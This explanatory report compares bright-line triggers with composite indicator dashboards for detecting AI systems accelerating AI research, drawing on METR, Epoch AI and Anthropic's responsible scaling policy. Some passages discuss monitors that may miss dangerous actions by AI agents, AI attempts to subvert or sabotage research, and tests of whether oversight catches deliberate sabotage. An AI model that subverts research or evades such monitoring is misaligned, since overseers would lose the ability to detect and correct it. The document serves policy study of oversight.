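# Composite indicator dashboards versus single bright-line triggers for AI self-acceleration

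## What is a trigger for AI self-acceleration, and what are the two designs?

AI self-acceleration means AI systems speeding up the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI systems. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps them develop the next generation of models. If each generation does research better than the last, progress may keep getting faster, and safety testing and government oversight may not keep up. Several researchers have therefore proposed triggers, which are rules, fixed in advance, that link a measured condition to an action such as a report, an inspection or a pause. There are two broad designs. A bright line uses one measurement and one fixed threshold. The alternative uses several measurements, either shown on a dashboard for people to weigh or combined by a formula into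 a single number, called a composite index.

### The feedback loop

The older name for AI self-acceleration is recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one still, and so on. For decades this was speculation, but now there are figures. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's briefing for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

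*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages. A better model gives the laboratory more research labour. More labour raises total research effort, unless too little computing power for experiments holds it back. More effort produces a better model, unless good ideas have become too hard to find. The loop can stall at any of these points, so even full automation of AI research need not lead to runaway progress.

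Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put a condition on it. Progress speeds up with no growth in staff or computing power when

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In existing data, the return to research is about 1, and the response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmark scores. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. The rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, and rising. By that estimate, AI was speeding up research, but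 the loop could not yet sustain an acceleration unaided.

That was in September 2026. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After reading it, Davidson judged the step from better models to more research labour much stronger than he had thought, but he still considered a later shortage of computing power plausible and said the outcome could go either way. He also expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster even if the loop never sustains itself, and he doubts that the world could handle that. A trigger that required proof of a self-sustaining loop would not fire in this case.

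Experts at a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. Their views rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new evidence may not settle the disagreement.

### Task speed, researcher uplift and progress rate

Much of the confusion about thresholds comes from mixing up three quantities. Task speed is how much faster someone finishes one job. Researcher uplift is how many times faster people work across all their tasks with AI help. The progress rate is how fast model capabilities improve compared with an earlier baseline period.

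A worked example by METR (2026) shows how a speedup on some tasks produces a smaller overall uplift. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer uses the spare two hours for four more pull requests, the day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures, well below the doubling in coding speed.

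Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, did a similar sum for a whole company. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. Suppose too that labour enters research progress with an exponent of 0.55, the rest depending on computing power:

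| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | reported by the company | 8× |
| Researcher uplift | 8^0.5 | 2.83× |
| Overall R&D speed-up | 2.83^0.55 | 1.77× |

Either of the top two rows would trigger a twofold threshold, but the bottom row would not. The inputs are also uncertain. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and Kwa calculates that a plausible correction for this would lower researcher uplift to around 2.

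Estimates of the uplift needed to speed up growth in capabilities vary more than those for speeding up R&D. Kwa estimates that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of R&D. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift needed to double the rate of capabilities progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute growth doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times allowing for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, the uplift has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra suspects the figure is now nearer ten, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's own estimate that doubling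 overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift the company then observed.

Similar speed-up figures can also measure different things. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8, almost exactly Kwa's figure for all of Anthropic's R&D, but it compares two AI models on the single task of making one training script run faster.

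### The parts of a trigger

This imaginary rule has five parts: "If the progress rate stays above twice its baseline for two quarters running, the company's safety board must notify the regulator within thirty days."

- **Indicator:** the progress rate.
- **Threshold:** twice the baseline.
- **Decision rule:** two quarters in a row, so that one odd reading does not count.
- **Action:** a notice to the regulator within thirty days.
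- **Decision-maker:** the safety board, which rules on whether the condition holds.

Companies already publish many indicators without the other four parts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what Anthropic and OpenAI report, including staff productivity and how often people must step in when an AI agent does research. Neither company has proposed values at which these metrics would lead to limits, so publishing them does not commit either company to act.

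It matters who decides whether a trigger has been met, because two honest readers can disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### One set of evidence, four designs

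Suppose a laboratory reports the following for one quarter. All the figures are invented.

| Indicator | Reading | Threshold | Reading ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rate, against baseline | 1.8× | 2× | 0.90 |
| Researcher uplift | 3× | 2.5× | 1.20 |
| Share of research that AI does with little supervision | 30% | 25% | 1.20 |
| AI errors that slip past human review, against last year | 1.2× | 1.5× | 0.80 |

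A **bright line** set at 2 on the progress rate does not fire, because the rate is 1.8. Anyone with the figure can check this, and the other three rows do not affect the result.

With a **dashboard**, a committee looks at all four rows and judges what they mean together. It might discount the uplift figure if it came from a staff survey. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Or the committee might worry that AI is doing more of the research while errors rise, and order an inspection. A different committee could reasonably wait another quarter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) supports leaving this room for judgment. It argues that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly and that several can make up for one another's weaknesses. One combination it treats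 as worrying is AI taking on more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rise.

A **composite index** replaces the committee with a formula. The plain average of the last column is 1.025, so an index with a threshold of 1 narrowly fires. If the progress rate counts for half the total and the other three rows share the rest equally, the same laboratory data give an index of 0.98, which does not fire. A formula can also count how many indicators are over their thresholds. A rule that requires any two of the four fires here, but one that requires three does not.

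A **hybrid trigger** uses a bright line to trigger a fixed minimum step and a dashboard to guide any further response. Because the minimum step can be mild, such as a confidential report to a regulator, the line can be set lower. With the line at 1.5 times the baseline, this evidence is enough to trigger the hybrid, so the laboratory must report and a committee then decides whether the other readings justify a stronger step. With the line at 2 times the baseline, the hybrid would have done no better than the plain bright line, so its advantage here comes from combining a low threshold with a mild response.

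In practice the designs overlap. A laboratory may well measure its progress rate with the ECI or a similar index, and then the single number it checks against the bright line is itself a composite of many tests.

### Hits and false alarms

To compare designs one has to count their mistakes, and a trigger can make two kinds. Here is an invented record covering forty quarters, four of which came just before a dangerous acceleration:

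| | Dangerous acceleration follows | No such acceleration follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | 3 (hits) | 9 (false alarms) |
| **Trigger does not fire** | 1 (miss) | 27 (correct silence) |

The hit rate is the share of real events before which the trigger fires. In this record it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which the trigger fires, here 9 out of 36, or 25%. Only three of the twelve alarms were real. When dangerous events are rare, even a modest false alarm rate means that most alarms are false.

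A miss leaves less time to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a laboratory that learns of the danger only when it arrives will be too late to put them in place. A false alarm can cause a needless pause, which delays useful work and may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. After several false alarms, the people who are supposed to act on them may stop taking them seriously. Lowering a threshold usually catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. A design is clearly better only if it reduces misses or false alarms without increasing the other. The right balance between them depends on the action the trigger sets off, since a needless report does far less harm than a needless pause.

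### Two proposals from spring 2025

In March 2025, Tom Davidson published *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which he called a rough research note on how AI companies could write self-acceleration into their safety policies. Davidson (2025) set the danger line at AI that could triple the pace of software progress relative to 2020–23. A laboratory that used to halve the computing power it needed for a given result every twelve months would then halve it every four. After a year, it would need one-eighth as much computing power because of better training algorithms alone.

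The trigger was to fire before that point, on either of two warning signs. The first was three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within eighteen months, plausibly because of AI. The long window guards against false alarms from a short run of luck. The second was one year's worth of progress within six months, with AI very likely the cause. If the cause was unclear, the laboratory should pause at least temporarily while it found out. Anthropic's later policy sets a similar threshold, a doubling of overall progress plausibly attributable to AI.

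A measurement of past progress is no use if the acceleration comes suddenly, so for the other sign the laboratory would test whether its AI could carry out a set of research tasks alone, for example five out of ten. The test would only have to be one that an AI capable of tripling progress would almost certainly pass. It would not have to predict the size of the speed-up.

If either sign appears, the laboratory should pause development unless it already has strong protections: security good enough to stop a state from stealing its models, safeguards against AI that secretly corrupts the development process, and an outside body to sign off on high-stakes decisions. This rule is two bright lines joined by an "or", and each is meant to catch cases the other would miss. Its weak point is the word "plausibly". Davidson expected the cause to be pretty obvious to people inside the laboratory, with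 surveys and controlled trials to settle any doubt, but that leaves an important judgement to the laboratory that would have to pause.

The paper by Clymer and colleagues followed in April, after a two-day workshop of twenty people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. International scientists had earlier called for no AI to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper set two thresholds in an attempt to make that call more concrete.

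A laboratory crosses Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the laboratory's software engineers and researchers. No company will carry out such layoffs as a test, so someone has to estimate the answer from indicators. The suggested ones are the volume of code that agents write, their ability to do tasks that take people weeks, and staff opinion of how much the agents help. By the time a laboratory crosses the threshold, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested for safety, and should have tools to catch AI agents misusing computing power.

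AI agents cross Threshold Two if they can improve, within about a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do so with only a handful of ordinarily skilled helpers and less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By the time agents cross the threshold, developers should be quickly telling their governments about any catastrophic risks, and their security should be able to stop both outsiders and the AI itself from stealing the software. The paper lists the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps staff, and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities as possible indicators.

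It sets no value for any of them. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are deadlines for having protections ready, and reaching one does not require anyone to act. They decline to propose a specific metric for Threshold Two because, they argue, foreseeing such a change takes diverse evidence that is hard to specify in advance. This is an argument for a dashboard, and it came a month after Davidson had proposed a bright line with numerical values.

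## Which signals could a trigger read, and what does each one miss?

Clymer and colleagues proposed no metric for their second threshold, but a working trigger needs one. The candidates fall into four families: tests of coding and research ability, estimates of how much AI speeds up staff, the division of work and computing power inside a laboratory, and the rate at which models improve. Some are leading signals, which change before research speeds up. Others lag and confirm a change that has already begun. Leading signals give more warning but are weaker evidence that an acceleration is coming.

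### Tests of coding and research ability

Capability tests are leading signals because AI has to be able to do a task before a laboratory can hand it over, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of CSET's 2025 workshop. The simplest tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, a benchmark can no longer measure progress. Adding harder questions helps only partly. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that, for the same number of questions, mixing difficulties covers a wider range of ability but makes the measurement noisier than using questions of similar difficulty.

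METR's time horizon measures AI ability in hours instead of percentages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours a year after that. The horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven.

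The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take more than fourteen months to go from the low end to the high end. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had estimated the human completion time rather than measured it. For the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

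In November 2026 METR published results from a larger set of tasks, including more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these are also the easiest to test. A trigger based only on such tasks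 could therefore overstate how close AI is to running research alone.

Toner and colleagues divide research work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. They warn that data on those levels may become available only shortly before full automation, which would leave little time to act after a trigger fires.

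Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement using its own staff's mistakes. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model then compared each suggestion with what the human had done. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The rise over time is informative, but the percentages depend heavily on which moments the test includes.

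### Staff surveys and code output

The easiest way to estimate a speedup is to ask the people who use AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because programmers in METR's earlier trial had overestimated their own speedup.

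Even a correct survey result would not settle what the uplift means for overall progress. Anthropic estimates that progress would double at ten times the observed uplift, or about 40 if the survey is taken at face value. Redwood Research guesses that an uplift of about 5 would be enough. The laboratory was therefore either a tenth of the way to the threshold or almost there, depending on which estimate is used.

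The wording and handling of a survey matter too. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D. METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected that the overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

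A trigger could use code output, which can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The amount of merged code had risen eightfold, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift is much lower, a factor of 2.83, and depends on a bottleneck.

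Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on work that AI does not speed up, such as deciding which experiments to run. If every project needs the two in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double the number of projects, because the other work would then fill the whole day. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Code output could only double as well, so an eightfold rise shows that the proportions are not fixed. Researchers must be using extra code partly in place of other work, for example by trying ten variants of an experiment where they would once have thought hard and tried two.

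Kwa therefore worked through a range of cases. In one, coding becomes 23 times faster, and researchers cut it from half their time to about a sixth and spend the rest on the bottleneck. In another, coding becomes only about four times faster, but researchers spend almost all their time on it. Both cases yield eight times as much code. Researcher uplift stays close to 2.8 across most of the range between them.

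This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. When code is easier to produce, people also use it for lower-priority work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without AI nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic did not save four years of research time. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at the company.

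Controlled experiments, which should settle the matter, are getting harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two problems with timing developers on tasks with and without AI. Developers hold back tasks they expect AI to speed up, which biases the sample. Many also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task less informative. METR's November comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoided the first problem by giving everyone the same task.

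Surveys and code counts lag behind capability, since staff must first adopt a model. They can still change before the rate of progress does, because faster research takes months to show up in a finished model.

### Who does the work, and where the computing power goes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

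For the first, Anthropic built an automation index. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, of which 378 were at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale resembles the one for self-driving cars:

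- **AL0:** no AI involvement.
- **Middle levels:** AI assists and then collaborates.
- **AL4:** AI leads, doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works entirely alone.

The share of work that AI leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That month, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and it did none of it entirely alone.

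The jump looks dramatic partly because the scale has steps. If AI at least collaborates on 90% of the work and leads 26%, nearly two-thirds of the work sits just below the "leads" level. A modest gain in reliability could move much of it up to that level within a few months. The index measures who does the work but not how much faster it gets done. Since Claude does the grading, its grading errors may have the same source as the work it grades.

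The measurement of computing power covers one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and compares the amounts used for AI development and safety research. Its advantage is that outsiders can check it. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). If laboratories hand research over to AI, more of their computing power should go to running models internally, so the split could be a sign of automation. But Toner and colleagues class spending patterns as trailing signals, and one week of data is too short to show a trend. The split is also a poor measure of safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model.

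### How the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress

Measuring the rate of progress requires a scale for comparing models from different years, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Anthropic's internal index is built on the same method.

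The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Here are two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Score on easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Score on harder benchmark (difficulty 160) |
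|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 145 | 82% | 18% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% |
| 175 | 99% | 82% |

As the index rises from 160 to 175, scores rise by only four percentage points on the easier benchmark but by 32 on the harder one. The index can therefore keep rising after scores on individual benchmarks near their maximum.

Epoch AI has only the benchmark scores, and must infer from them how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each estimate depends on the other, but a computer can find the values that best fit all the scores at once. If one model took both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch can place models that took only one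 of them on the same scale.

The units are arbitrary because Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes. Each score also has a margin of error. For example, Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The progress rate is the number of points that the best score gains per year, divided by the same figure for a baseline period. Choosing different anchor points would not change this ratio.

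Stretching one part of a benchmark's scale would change how much progress appears to accelerate. Suppose the best score goes from 120 to 130 in one year and from 130 to 150 in the next. The rate of progress appears to have doubled, but if each point above 130 represents half as much real improvement as a point below it, progress did not accelerate. The original and adjusted scales rank the models in the same order, and the benchmark scores alone cannot show which scale is right. Lewis (2026) makes this objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. It is the most serious problem for any trigger that relies on a ratio such as "twice as fast".

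A real acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score rose by 90% in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A bright line set at a doubling of the growth rate would have nearly fired because of a new training method. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic is a further doubling, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. The baseline for that estimate is the faster period that began in April 2024.

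The gains are also uneven. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three metrics that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the top two models on the index in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of Epoch's employee standard on real tasks from its own work.

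Anthropic's version, the AECI, has the advantage of including unreleased models. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes an early form that covered about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few of these overlap with the public ones, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. *Over eight months of progress in two* adds that the scores may be inflated if Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal tests.

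The rate of progress comes closest of the four families of signals to measuring the danger, but it lags the most, because a laboratory has to finish and test several models before it can tell a new trend from one unusually good release.

### Fourteen metrics instead of one

Chan and colleagues proposed tracking 14 metrics in March 2026, in four categories:

| Category | Metrics | A typical weakness |
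|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency | Test conditions differ from real research |
| Survey-based | Staff views on productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Defects and subversion can escape notice |
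| Organisational | Research headcount and performance; division of computing power; computing's share of R&D spending; what AI may do without approval | Headcount can change for unrelated reasons |

Chan and colleagues want the metrics read together because each has different weaknesses. Rising benchmark scores show that AI could do more research, but not that anyone is using it that way. If researchers also spend less time writing code and more time directing AI, the evidence that research is actually being automated is much stronger.

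Anthropic's oversight figures show why one number can mislead. In August 2026, its real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. That could mean the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of what they try. The sabotage test that Chan and colleagues propose would help distinguish these explanations by measuring how often the oversight system catches an AI instructed to cause harm.

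Some of the most useful metrics are commercially sensitive, including AI's role in high-stakes decisions and how computing power is divided. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting these confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

### Could every signal miss an explosion?

Better measurement may still not give a clear warning. Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could unfold. In an explosion, the feedback loop sustains itself. In a fizzle, AI takes over just as much research, but the loop stalls. In the third, AI automates coding and experiments but never some other essential task, which limits the pace. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

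The workshop's experts could not agree on whether to expect acceleration or a plateau, because each side could explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other saw a software problem that better tools would soon fix. A rising share of automated tasks might mean that the rest will follow, or only that laboratories are automating the easy tasks first. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. They still wanted companies to collect more data, and singled out measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions as both valuable and feasible.

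Eight months later, Anthropic reported its 26% figure, which partly meets that request. But a lab where AI leads a quarter of the research could be on any of the four paths.

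## What happened when Anthropic neared its own twofold threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, already had a rule for when figures like that 26% should lead to action. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Between August and November 2026, estimates came so close to twofold that Anthropic and METR, its outside evaluator, could not be sure whether the company had crossed the threshold. This episode is the fullest test so far of a bright line for self-acceleration.

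### The two conditions

The version in force took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic can meet its threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires both of these conditions:

- **Pace:** Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be double the rate that Anthropic would expect now without that help.
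- **Cause:** It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling here means as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years compound to an 81-fold gain, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

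The pace condition has two comparisons because AI might only be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability index once rose by 14 points a year. Ideas have since become harder to find, and without AI the index would now rise by 10. With AI it rises by 22. That is 2.2 times what Anthropic would expect without AI, but only about 1.6 times the earlier pace, so the company has not met the threshold. Anthropic settled this point in the July revision, reasoning that progress might continue at the same pace if the slowdown kept offsetting AI's help, and that the threshold is meant to detect the onset of runaway self-improvement.

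Anthropic had also reworked the definition in April, so it changed the definition twice in the five months before the first serious test. It admits in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing the line doesn't oblige the company to stop. Until February 2026 the policy had contained something closer to that. Semafor reported that Anthropic had pledged to stop training beyond a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, and that it dropped the pledge partly because competitors had made no such promise. Under the new policy Anthropic plans to respond with:

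- ambitious research into security;
- central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems;
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do;
- published reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic promises to delay development only in special cases. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Another is when every such competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment.

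### The August risk report

Anthropic published a risk report in mid-August, covering the period up to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less confidence, and that its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's summary in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had causes other than AI, though it believed AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

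METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

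The public report described 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2", which would also be true of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the figure was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates, so it could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not yet done so. METR complained that the public version understated the acceleration.

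### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

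The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR did not ask to try these models. Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything not already public. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

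| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that distribution gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

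METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable. The choice of figure matters because 1.4 is well below the twofold threshold and 1.9 is almost at it.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying pace. Including the newer internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) to about 1.9. But Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow just before late 2025, which may make the later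 rise look bigger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

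Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence.

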